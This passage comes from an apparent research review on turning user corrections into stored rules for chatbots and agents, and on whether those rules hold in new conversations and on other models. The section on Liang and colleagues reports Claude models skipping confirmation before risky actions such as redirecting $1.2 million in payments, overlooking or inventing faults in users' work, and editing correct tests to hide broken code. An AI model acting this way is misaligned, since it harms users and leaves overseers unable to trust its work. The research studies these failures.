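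Their instruction would probably have prevented P7's rule, which mentions only the budget. But it might have turned a complaint about walnut cake into a principle about respecting dietary needs, which is as vague as P11's rule for FoodBot. It also discourages the model from keeping details that should stay, such as the contract limits Wahi wanted to preserve.

The system then groups similar principles, and for each group it summarises the five most central ones. The researchers tried summarising whole groups, but for large groups this produced some long principles that just listed every detail. Finally, the system scores each principle by how well it predicts people's choices:

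score = correct predictions / (comparisons where the principle is relevant + 9)

Adding 9 to the denominator lowers a rule's score most when the rule is rarely relevant. Suppose a rule about walnut cake is relevant to three comparisons and predicts all of them correctly. It scores 3/(3 + 9), or 0.25. A rule about clear structure that is relevant to 300 comparisons and correct in 210 scores 210/(300 + 9), or about 0.68. The cake rule would have to be relevant to at least 20 comparisons, and correct in all of them, to score higher.

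This is a sensible way to choose ten principles for a chatbot that serves everyone. It could be a bad way to choose rules for one user, because the score counts how often a principle is right but not how much each case matters. A rule about an allergy may apply only a few times a year and still be the most important on the list.

Bell and colleagues compared their list of ten principles with ten from an existing method, Inverse Constitutional AI, which infers principles from people's choices without using their reasons. They asked 50 people to rate individual principles on several qualities, including whether each was "broadly applicable across different contexts". On a five-point scale, the new list averaged 4.339 for this quality and the older method's list averaged 4.397. The difference of 0.058 was well within the margin of error of 0.177, so using people's reasons had not made the principles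 noticeably more or less general.

Both averages are high, which is unsurprising for principles such as "Provide helpful, relevant information to the user". Neither list included a narrow rule, so the ratings can't show whether people would notice one. People also rated only how widely a principle could apply, regardless of what anyone wanted, so they would presumably give the rule against walnut cake the same low rating whether or not the user had a nut allergy.

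A separate group of 51 people compared the two complete lists. For their own use, 41 preferred the new list and 10 the older one. Half of the new list's principles came from a survey that asked people what they wanted from AI in general. The older list came only from reactions to particular replies, and it deals almost entirely with style and helpfulness. So a list can have poor coverage even when each of its rules is general.

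Bell and colleagues argue that people rarely comment on things a chatbot already does well, and that serious risks seldom come up in ordinary conversations. Their keyword counts fit this. Words related to fairness appeared in 11.5 per cent of the survey answers but in only 0.7 per cent of the reasons for preferring a reply. For tone, the figures were 25.5 and 3.6 per cent.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each list and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The model trained on the older list gave harmful or violent suggestions in 37 per cent of its replies, compared with 11 per cent for the other model. The researchers classified the replies themselves. The two models did about equally well on standard tests of knowledge and social bias.

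A tool that only collects complaints would have the same gap, however well it generalised each one. The praise button in ConstitutionMaker could help because it lets people record something the chatbot already does well, though P7's budget rule came from this kind of praise.

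## Whether the rules hold in new conversations

In the ConstitutionMaker study, participants tried out their rules in the conversations that had produced them, so a rule that was too narrow usually looked fine. Other studies have since tested rules and notes in new conversations, but most could detect only rules that were too narrow or only rules that were too broad.

### What a test needs

The tester first has to freeze the rules, which means that nobody changes them or gives more feedback once testing starts. Otherwise a better reply might come from a new correction instead of the old rule. The tester then needs held-out conversations of several kinds. For the user with a nut allergy who complained about walnut cake, they might be:

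| The user asks | What should happen | A rule that fails here |
|---|---|---|
| for a birthday cake | The chatbot suggests one without nuts | "Be mindful of the user's diet" (too vague) |
| for biscuits to go with coffee | The chatbot suggests some without nuts | "Do not suggest walnut cake" (too narrow) |
| whether walnuts grow in France | The chatbot answers as usual | "Never mention nuts" (too broad) |

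The tester also needs the replies that the chatbot would have given without the rule. Without them, the tester wouldn't notice that a rule like P7's had made VacationBot stop asking useful questions. Finally, the tester has to decide what the user wanted without relying on the rule's wording. The rule against walnut cake would pass if judged by its own wording, which doesn't cover biscuits.

### How TellOnce decides what to keep

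Zhou and colleagues came fairly close to such a test with TellOnce, their system for coding agents, which has to determine from each message whether the user wants a lasting change. A language model first checks the message on its own, and uncertain cases count as possible corrections. A further step uses the recent conversation to list what the user rejects, what they still accept and what lasting behaviour they seem to want, with exact quotations. The list is provisional, and TellOnce checks it against the user's words and the existing rules before storing anything.

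A user who asks the agent to reorganise some code might add, "for this refactor only, add no dependencies", meaning no extra software packages. TellOnce treats this as part of the task and stores no rule. If the user writes "in this project, do not add new dependencies", it stores a rule for that project after that one statement. It keeps an exception with the rule it modifies, so that later corrections can update a single rule.

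TellOnce requires every rule to rest on the user's words, so it would probably not have written P7's budget rule. P7 clicked on a ready-made reason and never typed anything about a budget. But the same requirement makes it hard to widen a rule. A message that says only "no walnuts, please" supports a rule about walnuts but not one about almonds.

Zhou and colleagues tested this step separately on 192 instructions. They took 24 behaviours from real correction logs and worded each one in eight ways, varying how long the instruction should last, where it applied and whether it was clear when to act on it. The system rejected all 48 instructions meant for a single task and deferred all 24 that left it unclear when to act. It kept 113 of the 120 instructions that should have become rules. Two judges agreed that it had preserved the intended behaviour, scope and trigger in 105 of the 120.

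This test could detect an over-specific rule because the researchers fixed the correct scope in advance. However, they did not report how many errors were too narrow and how many too broad. The instructions also stated their own scope, so the test measured how well the system preserves a stated scope rather than how well it guesses the scope of a remark like "too long".

TellOnce also turns rules into automatic checks where it can. A simple program can check a word limit, while a language model judges rules that need interpretation. Before using a check, the system generates three to nine test cases, including at least one where the rule should not apply. A separate model call labels them without seeing the expected answers, and TellOnce activates the check only if all the labels and results agree. But the test cases come from the rule, so, like C3PO's questions, they could reinforce a rule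 that is too narrow.

### Later tasks without further corrections

For the main test, Zhou and colleagues wrote three user profiles containing preferences with their conditions and exceptions. A language model played each user based on the profile, which the agents were not given. When an agent broke a preference, the model corrected the agent in ordinary language, at most once per question.

The agents worked on two benchmarks. In ClawArena, an agent answers a series of questions about a folder of files that changes along the way. In the travel-planning part of MemoryArena, an agent plans a group's trip over several requests. The learning phase contained 240 questions from ClawArena and 211 from MemoryArena. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agents on 474 new questions from ClawArena and 415 from MemoryArena, with no further corrections.

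The table shows how often an agent violated at least one preference that applied to the question, as a percentage averaged over the three simulated users. Lower is better. Mem0 and PGMem are other memory systems. In the column "rules as text", the agent received all of TellOnce's stored rules in its prompt, without TellOnce's selection and checking.

| Benchmark and model | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce's rules as text | TellOnce in full |
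|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 83.1 | 73.6 | 54.6 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 58.7 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 96.1 | 88.1 | 86.3 | 68.8 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 53.6 | 36.5 | 16.8 | 13.6 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 47.5 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 12.6 |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 33.8 | 32.7 | 18.2 | 14.5 |

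TellOnce had the lowest violation rate in all six cases, and its task scores were within about 1.6 points of the best alternative. With GPT-5.6 Luna on ClawArena, the violation rate was 73.6 per cent with PGMem and 34.7 per cent with TellOnce. About half of this improvement came from the rules themselves, since the rate was 54.6 per cent when the agent had the rules as text. The rest came from how TellOnce used them.

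Choosing the relevant rules for each task lowered the rate by 1.0 to 4.8 points across the six cases. On ClawArena, checking the agent's work and asking for revisions lowered it by another 15 to 16 points. This agrees with the researchers' separate diagnostic, in which six models often broke rules that were in their prompts. On MemoryArena, the same process lowered the rate much less, because agents already followed most of the rules when given them as text.

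The comparison with the other systems is uneven. At test time PGMem retrieved only one passage, while Mem0 and TellOnce could each give the agent up to 24,000 characters of text. TellOnce also used extra computation to select and check rules, and the researchers did not match computation across methods.

An over-specific rule would raise the violation rate in this test, because the hidden profile defines what the user wants independently of the rule. But a vague or missing rule would also raise the rate, as would an agent that ignored the rule, and the study did not sort the remaining violations by cause. The rules also came from many corrections, so a later correction could have widened a rule that started out too narrow.

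This measure could easily miss a rule that is too broad. An agent that follows a rule where the user doesn't want it loses no points on it unless the agent breaks another preference. The agent might lose points on the task itself, but there is no equivalent of the near-scope questions that Stephan and colleagues used for feedback such as the instruction about Python code.

One smaller experiment measured both how often the system missed rules relevant to a task and how often it selected irrelevant ones. With 47 stored rules, it found 93.3 per cent of the relevant rules, and 84.8 per cent of those it selected were relevant. With 497 rules, these figures fell to 80.0 and 70.2 per cent, so both errors were more common with the longer list.

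The simulated users are another reason for caution. GPT-6 Luna played the users, wrote the rules and judged the violations, although the judge did not know which method had produced each answer. Writing correct rules may therefore be easier for it here than it would be with real people's remarks. Zhou and colleagues compared the simulation with 790 moments from the real work of five AI researchers. The simulation usually identified when the researcher had made a correction, but when it had to make one itself, its feedback matched the preference behind the real correction in only 66.8 per cent of cases.

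Another experiment tested feedback meant to improve the work itself, such as comments on mistakes in code. After agents learned from 60 coding tasks, the quality of their first attempts at 49 others rose from 36.4 to 38.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 37.0 to 38.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These gains are much smaller than those for personal preferences, perhaps because a mistake in one program is less likely to recur in another.

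### Rules from single sessions

TellOnce's rules could improve over hundreds of questions, but each rule that Wang and colleagues extracted for UNO came from one session, in which a user reacted to a reply. They tested UNO on MemoryBench, which contains sessions with a simulated user for learning and new questions for testing. The table shows normalised scores (higher is better) for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on two of the four types of task.

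| What the model used | Short question, long answer | Short question, short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the logs | 74.43 | 72.35 |
| Similar past sessions, as text | 73.22 | 72.96 |
| Rules from similar past sessions, as text | 71.50 | 67.74 |
| Training on all the sessions together | 70.95 | 74.73 |
| Training on groups of similar sessions (UNO) | 77.09 | 76.26 |

When the software retrieved the rules and put them in the prompt, the replies were worse than without any rules. The unedited sessions made little difference to the replies, so converting them into rules made them less useful for new questions. The table shows results for retrieval by similarity of meaning, and retrieval by matching keywords led to the same pattern.

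Wang and colleagues suggest that the rules added noise and did not generalise to the new questions. The rules may have been over-specific, but they could also have been too broad, because UNO's rules lack conditions. For example, a rule to emphasise real-world impact might suit a news report about an academic paper but spoil a technical summary of the same paper. The scores measure the quality of replies, so they can show that rules did harm but not which error caused it.

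Training on groups of similar sessions worked better. UNO matches each new question to the nearest group and uses what the model learned there. If no group is close enough, the model answers as if it had never seen the logs. The groups therefore partly determine when a lesson applies, without anyone having to write the condition down. The training data also differed from the retrieved rules, because the researchers made candidate replies from both the rules and the original sessions and kept the better ones.

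UNO also scored higher than the unmodified model on all four types of task, and did so again with phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. In a further test using records of real conversations, an automatic judge compared new replies with the original ones, and UNO won more of these comparisons than the alternatives. However, UNO pools feedback from many users, so none of these results shows whether a rule suited the person who complained.

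### Corrections that have a right answer

An over-specific rule is easier to recognise when new cases have an objectively right answer, as they do in *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system answers questions about a table of 159 records from trials of a class of cancer drugs. Some questions need information that the table implies but doesn't contain, such as which protein a drug targets. Each rule is a short program that derives this information from the table, for example from the drug's name.

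The researchers supplied the correct answers to 299 questions in place of an expert's corrections. The system used these to write 24 programs, each of which had to reproduce at least 90 per cent of the corrected values. If there were at least six different values, the system set aside 30 per cent of them to test the program. This let it check for rules that fit only the cases they came from before storing them. It could not test look-up tables, such as lists of drug names, in this way.

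On 1,201 other questions, the average F1 score rose from 77.9 to 84.9 per cent. F1 combines the share of right answers that the system found with the share of its answers that were right. The researchers then repeated the experiment with corrections from only half of the trials. For the other half, the share of correct values rose from 84.1 to 90.5 per cent. Memorising the corrected trials would not have produced this improvement.

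This is good evidence that rules drawn from corrections can work on new cases, but a new trial often involves a familiar drug. A program that only listed the drugs in the corrected trials could still do well on many of the other trials. A stricter test would have used drugs that appeared in none of the corrections. Each rule also came from many corrected values, so it did not depend on a single exchange.

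On one of the 31 types of question, which covered drugs that block VEGF, a protein involved in blood-vessel growth, the score fell from 100 to 5.9 per cent. The system had applied a rule too broadly, reusing it from a neighbouring type of question. This type had only 17 questions and lowered the average by about 1.3 points, so the overall gain of 7 points hid the failure. Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that an expert should approve each learned rule before the system uses it. The tests involved no clinicians, so they do not show whether experts would catch such mistakes.

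### Strangers talking to other people's chatbots

No future users tried the ConstitutionMaker chatbots. But Park, Zamfirescu-Pereira and Kulkarni (2025) let strangers try the chatbots in their study, *Model Behavior Specification by Leveraging LLM Self-Playing and Self-Improving*. Twelve people each built two chatbots, one with ordinary prompt-writing tools and one with the researchers' tool, VisionForge. One chatbot commented on poems and was not allowed to give compliments. The other answered questions about a professor's research and was not allowed to suggest contacting her.

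VisionForge has the chatbot talk to a simulated user and flags the conversation when the chatbot breaks the ban. It then identifies what triggered the mistake and uses a model to add instructions for each trigger to the chatbot's prompt. The rules therefore come from several conversations, though the user is simulated.

The researchers illustrate this with a fictional professor who doesn't want prospective students to contact her. After five simulated conversations, VisionForge rewrote the prompt so that the ban applied when a user asked about any of about a dozen subjects, including the professor's projects, her department and social media data analysis. The professor's wish had no such condition, so the new rule is too narrow. It wouldn't cover a student who asked about housing, for example. The new prompt also told the chatbot to help users find information with little involvement from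 professors, which might cover some of the gap.

Even so, the chatbots built with VisionForge followed the ban more reliably. Park and colleagues ran ten conversations of up to ten messages between each chatbot and a simulated user. For the chatbot about the professor, the median score for avoiding the forbidden behaviour was 96 out of 100 with VisionForge and 77 without it. For the poetry chatbot, the medians were 93 and 44. The simulated users played much the same roles as those in the examples, a prospective student or a poet looking for feedback, so the test conversations may have resembled the ones that shaped the rules.

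In a more independent test, 60 strangers chatted with poetry chatbots without knowing which tool had produced them. In one study, 30 people rated the chatbots' quality, and in the other, 30 tried to get the chatbots to compliment them. The VisionForge chatbots were better at avoiding compliments (p < .001), with no loss of quality.

People trying to get a compliment will approach the subject in many ways, so the study could have exposed a condition that was too narrow. The quality ratings might also have revealed a ban that was far too broad, if the chatbot had become useless for feedback. But the study included no borderline cases, such as a poet asking which line works best. The researchers also chose the forbidden behaviour themselves, so the study could not test whether a rule captured what its author wanted.

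The twelve builders didn't notice the improvement and rated their success about the same with both tools. Some said the ordinary tool gave them more control. Their satisfaction therefore didn't reliably show how the chatbots behaved with other people, which is a reason to doubt the ratings in the ConstitutionMaker study too.

Park and colleagues also made a rating guideline from a film critic's scores and comments on five films. Two models then predicted the critic's ratings for 100 test films. Compared with a prompt that only described how often he gave each rating, the guideline raised the average F1 score from 0.57 to 0.74 with GPT-4o mini, but only from 0.67 to 0.69 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. A guideline that fitted only the original five films would have done poorly on the test films. The result is encouraging for rules drawn from few examples, but with only one critic we can't tell how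 often this works.

### Notes in situations where they should not apply

Liang and colleagues looked for the opposite error, notes that are too broad. They ran each of five Claude models through 120 sessions, one for each pairing of 20 small chores with six ways of telling the model to stop asking for confirmation. Each note came from a single correction. On the researchers' five-level scale of breadth, a model judge rated 93.0 per cent of the 599 notes as broader than the instruction. The median instruction was at level 1 and the median note at level 3.

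The researchers then loaded the notes into new sessions with high-stakes tasks, where the agent could find a good reason to ask the user before acting. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had deleted some test results after the user replied, "Go ahead, no need to check with me." In a later session, a requested change would have sent about $1.2 million in payments to an unverified account. The model applied the change in all ten attempts when it had its note about the deletion, and in none of ten without memory.

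The table shows how often each model acted without checking, as a percentage. Some sessions had no memory, some had the transcript of the original chore, and some had the model's own note. There were 100 everyday tasks, such as cancelling a care visit, and 100 coding tasks.

| Model | Everyday: no memory | Transcript | Note | Coding: no memory | Transcript | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4 | 33.7 | 79.0 | 0.6 | 33.2 | 81.3 |
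| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6 | 22.6 | 57.6 | 0.4 | 11.4 | 49.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9 | 13.7 | 39.1 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 38.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3 | 17.0 | 16.1 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 5.0 |

The original tasks all involved coding, but the notes affected everyday tasks just as much. For three of the models, notes did much more harm than transcripts, so losing the details of the exchange made the problem worse. Keeping the exchange did not fully solve it, because Opus 4.8 went wrong about equally often with notes and transcripts.

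The models dropped limits the user had expressed. In another version, the user said "you should prioritize speed here" when asking for a chore to be done. Only 32 of the 575 resulting notes tied the priority to that task. Most turned it into a lasting goal, and Sonnet 4.6 then skipped checks in 51 to 72 per cent of the high-stakes tasks.

Similar effects appeared when users talked about feedback. In ten messages, users described a painful event and asked for kindness, and in ten others they complained that people had let their mistakes through. Each model wrote a note after each message and later assessed unrelated work that the user had supposedly produced.

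With notes from requests for kindness, models overlooked more faults. Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem to a better one in 21 per cent of pairs without the notes and 55 per cent with them. In one case, a user who had failed an exam asked for kindness that night and said they could not bear criticism of a bicycle they were repairing. Opus 4.7 then had to comment on a probability calculation that ended in 12/221 instead of 11/221. It missed the error in two of ten attempts without a note, but with nine of the ten notes from such requests. The effect was smaller across all 992 incorrect solutions, where missed errors rose from 15.6 to 21.8 per cent.

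The complaints about lenient feedback had the opposite effect. The share of 40 sound arguments in which Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws rose from about 1 per cent to about 60 per cent. Liang and colleagues treat all the later tasks as outside the scope of the original conversation, but that is debatable here. A student who regrets lenient marking probably wants strict comments on later work, but not invented mistakes. So the note may have applied in the right situation and still made the assessment worse, as P7's rule did to VacationBot's questions.

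More experience did not reliably help. In a further experiment, agents repaired outdated tests for correct code, then met correct tests that failed because the code was broken. After one repair session, Sonnet 4.6's notes led it to alter the correct test and hide the fault in 52.0 per cent of cases, compared with 11.0 per cent without memory. After fifteen sessions, the figure was 99.3 per cent. Opus 4.8 was less consistent, with 41.2 per cent after ten sessions and 17.8 per cent after fifteen. There were only six notes for each model at each stage, so some of the variation may be chance. Still, repeating the same kind of exchange gives the model no example of when the lesson does not apply.

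These tests could not have detected an over-specific note, because every later task was designed to fall outside the note's intended scope. A note that mentioned only one deleted file would have looked perfect, even if the user was tired of confirming every small deletion. The researchers also built the tasks to provoke failures, so the percentages don't show how often such notes cause harm in ordinary use.

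### Why some notes are too broad and some rules too narrow

The different prompts could explain why the errors go in opposite directions. ConstitutionMaker's prompt steers the model towards a specific rule with a condition. Liang and colleagues told the model to keep "a note about this user" that would "help them in future sessions", which gives it a reason to describe the person and leave out the file it has just deleted. Neither study tested this explanation by giving the same feedback to both prompts.

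The hypothesis can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 received the same kind of instruction as the Claude models and wrote narrower notes. Only 15 per cent of its notes about confirmation stated a standing rule, far less than for any Claude model, and 22 per cent of its notes tied the request for speed to the original task, compared with 6 per cent. It still acted without checking more often with its notes than with no memory.

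The feedback also differed in scope. A remark about confirmation like "you don't need to keep asking me" already sounds like a general preference, since "keep" refers to a habit. P7's ready-made reason, about the budget, named one question in one reply. Even a prompt that followed the wording closely would have produced a broader rule from the remark than from P7's reason.

Each study could also have missed some errors. In the ConstitutionMaker study, a rule that was too broad might have caused trouble only in conversations that nobody had. Liang and colleagues tested only situations where a note should have had no effect. Their figure of 93.0 per cent and the "rare instances" in the ConstitutionMaker study therefore do not show that broad rules are more common than narrow ones.

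## Whether the rules hold on other models

A rule copied into another chatbot's prompt keeps its wording and therefore its stated scope, but its applied scope can change because that depends on the model using the rule.

A rule's usefulness also depends on the model's habits. Suppose a user wants answers of about 200 words, but the chatbot usually writes 400. The user complains, and the tool writes the rule "Make your replies half as long." This works until the user switches to a chatbot that already writes 200 words, which then cuts its answers to 100. The rule "Keep replies to about 200 words" would have suited both chatbots. The first rule is unusual in being over-specific to the model that wrote the criticised reply, rather than to the subject of the conversation.

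Compliance alone doesn't show that a rule works on a new model. A model that already did what the user wanted in 95 of 100 conversations could ignore the rule and still appear to follow it 95 per cent of the time. As with new conversations, the tester needs to know what the model does without the rule.

### What it means for rules to work on several models

Researchers can report success on several models after quite different experiments:

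- Sharing a rule: one model writes the rule and another follows it.
- Keeping a rule: a newer version replaces the model, and the old rule stays in the prompt.
- Relearning: the same method runs on several models, and each model gets its own rules.

Most of the multi-model results in the tests on new conversations come from relearning. Relearning shows that the method works on several models, but not that any particular rule does.

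In the main TellOnce experiments, each coding agent started with an empty store of rules for each simulated user and benchmark. GPT-6 Luna wrote the rules for all the agents, so the rules did pass from one model to another. But an agent received a rule about a preference only after it broke that preference and the user corrected it, so each store reflected the mistakes of the agent that later used it. Zhou and colleagues ran each combination separately, so GPT-5.6 Sol never received the rules learned from Claude Haiku 4.5's mistakes.

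This makes the differences between the agents hard to interpret. On ClawArena, Haiku violated preferences about twice as often as GPT-5.6 Luna when both used TellOnce. Haiku may have been worse at following rules, or its corrections may have produced worse rules. On MemoryArena, the three agents' violation rates ended within two points of each other, but Haiku had started with far fewer violations, so the rules lowered its rate by about 23 points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by about 43.

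In the main experiments by Liang and colleagues, each model used only notes it had written itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without checking far more often with its notes than Claude Fable 5 did with its own. Fable 5 might have written safer notes, or it might have been careful whatever the notes contained. Giving every model every other model's notes would separate these explanations. Five Claude models make 25 pairings of writer and user, and these experiments cover the five in which a model uses its own notes.

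In the sessions with raw transcripts, the scripted user pushed back with the same phrases whichever model was doing the chore, so the transcripts should have been more alike than the notes. The models still differed widely in how often they acted without checking. Part of the difference therefore seems to come from how each model uses its memory, although the transcripts were not identical because they also contained each model's own messages.

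Models also differ in how well they write rules. When Zhou and colleagues repeated their test on 192 instructions with three models, Gemma 4 31B made the right decision about storing the rule, its scope and its trigger in 175 cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 173 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 160. Gemma and Luna deferred all 24 instructions that left it unclear when to act, while Haiku deferred only 18. A comparison of how well models follow rules should therefore use rules written by the same model.

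### One user's preferences on six models

The closest to a direct test of sharing rules between models is a smaller experiment in which Zhou and colleagues gave six models the same user's preferences. In 32 long transcripts from about two months of one person's work with coding agents, they found 142 cases where the user had corrected something an agent did, such as leaving debug files behind. They turned 19 cases into test tasks and removed the preference from each task's wording. The tasks included 29 checks of whether the agent had respected a preference. One researcher labelled the checks and a second audited them.

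The researchers then varied what the agents knew about the preferences. In one condition, the agents used Mem0, which retrieved up to five stored memories for each task. In two others, they received rules in plain text, such as an instruction to remove temporary files before stopping. The table shows the average share of checks that the six models satisfied.

| What the agent had | Checks satisfied |
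|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| All 29 rules as plain text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules as plain text | 54.0% |
| Scoped rules plus checking | 70.1% |

The models satisfied almost a third of the checks without any rules, presumably because some of the preferences matched what they did anyway. Plain-text rules raised the share by about 23 percentage points, but the agents still failed nearly half of the checks. Removing the irrelevant rules didn't help. It made a difference of one point, which is fewer than two of the 174 judgements if each model was judged once on each check, so a list of 29 rules was probably not too long for these models. Zhou and colleagues report that agents often acknowledged a correction or repeated the rule in their plan, then dropped it while working on the main task.

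The condition that combined scoped rules with checking did best, but it changed two things at once. It used 47 structured entries, which covered the same preferences as the 29 plain rules but kept more detail about when each one applied. It also added criteria for judging whether the agent had complied. In an earlier version of the paper, which called the system TRACE, an agent that failed a check had to try again, up to three more times. The 16-point gain over relevant rules alone could come from clearer scope, checking or both. The later experiments point to checking, which lowered violations on ClawArena far more than selecting the relevant rules did.

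The paper plots each model's result but gives numbers only for the averages. Small differences between the models would mean little, because a single check changes a model's result by 3.4 percentage points.

The experiment shows that the same sentence can be in several models' prompts without reliably changing what they do. It provides little evidence about over-specific rules, because the researchers wrote the 29 plain rules by hand to match the preferences that the checks tested, and they chose preferences that had caused trouble repeatedly. A rule drawn from one remark has neither advantage. As in the main experiments, the score could also miss cases where a model applied a rule too widely. No model received rules learned from its own mistakes for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much less effective a rule is on a different model.

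### Principles carried from GPT-4o to other models

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) transferred principles from one model to others in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. GPT-4o derived a short list of principles from 65 comparisons in which people had chosen the better of two replies. A model then used the list to predict the choices in 65 new comparisons.

In another version, the researchers reversed every choice, so that the principles had to favour the replies people had rejected. This tested whether a model was using the list, because its usual judgement would lead it to the wrong answer. They gave two Claude models the list that had done best on the original 65 reversed comparisons. The table shows the share of new comparisons each model predicted correctly, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

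| Model using the list | Without the list | With GPT-4o's list | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 70% | 44 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 59% | 35 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 37% | 60% | 23 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo hardly benefited. In a separate run with six of GPT-4o's lists, its average rose from 36 to 39 per cent, while GPT-4o reached 66 per cent with the same lists. When the researchers left people's choices as they were, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 67 per cent with the lists and 65 per cent without them. The 67 per cent alone could suggest that GPT-4o's principles worked well on GPT-3.5-Turbo, even though they may have had no effect.

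Findeis and colleagues consider the Claude results promising evidence that the principles were not fitted too closely to GPT-4o. That is reasonable for this list, but the repeated runs all used the same one. With 65 comparisons, the standard error is about six points, so the two Claude models can't be ranked. It is also unclear why they did worse than GPT-4o. They may have understood its principles differently, or they may be worse at judging replies by any list of principles. Testing them on a list that Claude had written would have helped to show which explanation is right.

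The result may not apply to rules for a chatbot, because the models in this experiment judged replies but did not write any. The method also discards principles relevant to fewer than a tenth of the comparisons, so a rule as narrow as the one against walnut cake would probably never have reached Claude.

### Optimised prompts on other models

Researchers have more often tested whether whole prompts work on other models. In prompt optimisation, software tries many versions of a prompt on one model and keeps the one with the best score. Like a critique, this often means revising the wording in response to the model's mistakes, but it uses many test questions with known answers instead of one person's reaction.

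A prompt revised to correct one model's mistakes can be of little use to a model that makes different ones. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) took system prompts (the standing instructions at the start of a prompt) optimised for one model and tried them on others, using 400 questions from a test of logical inference between sentences. The effect was mostly neutral or negative, with an average change in accuracy of −1.4 per cent. The models gave the same answer as before to about 90 per cent of the questions.

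*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) reported more encouraging results. It shortened prompts containing worked examples separately for each of six models, then ran every shortened prompt on all six. Most worked on other models, but the one shortened for Qwen-2.5-32b failed on all five others at the setting with the least randomness. Model size was a poor predictor of transfer, since prompts shortened for a 9-billion-parameter model transferred better than those for a 72-billion-parameter one.

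Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tested this with newer models. They started with the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move" and used six optimisation methods to improve it for each of eight models. The same model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, proposed new wording whenever a method needed a model to do so. They then took the best prompt for each of seven models and ran it unchanged on the other seven. They had no optimised prompt to test from the eighth model, GPT-5.6 Luna, because optimisation hadn't improved on its original one.

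Of the 49 pairings, 31 raised the average share of puzzles solved, 16 lowered it and two left it unchanged. The prompt that had helped its own model most was written for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, and it made five of the seven other models worse. The prompt from Jev 1.13, a weak model that can only choose from a list of legal moves, helped all seven others by between 0.18 and 3.10 percentage points. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.49 to 17.59 per cent, higher than the best average from optimising prompts directly for DeepSeek, which was 16.28 per cent.

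A prompt that does very well on one model may do so partly because it fits that model's peculiarities, while a prompt with modest results may contain advice that helps any model. The best prompts for Flash Lite consisted mostly of worked examples, while several other models did best with longer written advice. Advice may transfer better than examples, but the experiment did not test this separately. Lesort and colleagues also chose each prompt by its score on the test puzzles themselves, which exaggerates how well it suited its own model. Many of the changes in score were small enough to be due to chance.

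The chess results give some reason to expect that a general rule, such as one telling VacationBot to gather context before giving advice, would help on several models. They give less reason to expect this of a rule that the user accepted because it fixed one model's reply. But chess puzzles have right answers, and neither these prompts nor GPT-4o's principles came from a single criticised reply. None of these experiments tested a rule drawn from such a reply on a second model.

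### When a newer version replaces the model

The company behind a chatbot can replace the model without the user choosing to switch, while the user's rules stay in the prompt. A rule may therefore remain long after the fault it corrected has disappeared. If the new model already writes short replies, a user who still has the rule "Make your replies half as long" may get curt replies and blame the model.

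*Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) calls the adaptation of an old prompt to a new model prompt migration, and gives the example of a move from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o. It describes the task as:

minimise R_T(p), subject to p ∈ N(p_S*)

Here p_S* is the prompt tuned for the old model, R_T(p) measures how badly the new model does with prompt p, and N(p_S*) is the set of prompts that preserve what worked in p_S*. The condition is there because revising a prompt only in response to errors can quickly overwrite instructions it depends on. The paper's method therefore also records what works, much as the praise button in ConstitutionMaker does. The same could happen to a list of rules if a user keeps criticising the new model and the tool keeps replacing old rules.

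A new model from the same company may not respond to a prompt as the old one did. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites earlier findings that the best prompt templates do not transfer even within a single family of models. A template is the layout of a prompt, so these findings do not show that the content of a rule would also fail to transfer.

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) transferred agents' stored state between GLM, Gemma and DeepSeek models and measured how often the agents still complied after pressure. The differences between models were small, at 3.3 percentage points for GLM and Gemma, 2.5 for Gemma and DeepSeek, and 0.7 for GLM and DeepSeek. Only the last difference could easily be due to chance.

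Agents moved to Gemma with their stored state behaved more like the model they had come from, while those moved to GLM behaved more like GLM without the stored state. However, all three models complied in at least 93.8 per cent of cases to begin with, so the stored state could do little to improve compliance. Users are more likely to write rules about things a chatbot often gets wrong, and a change of model could matter much more for those rules.

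## Ways to set a rule's scope before it is stored

A narrow rule can stay in the prompt through many conversations and several models before anyone notices what it leaves out. A tool can check the rule's scope earlier, while the user and the original exchange are still available. Most methods add information from the user, test cases or later feedback, but one only changes how the model words its guess about the scope.

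### Asking the user

In the worked example about P7's praise, where his list of reasons also included a general one about gathering context, no candidate rule had a final probability above 0.36. Any rule the tool wrote would therefore have at least a 64 per cent chance of being wrong. If the user can answer reliably, a question is worth asking whenever a wrong rule would be more than about 1.6 times as bad for them as being asked.

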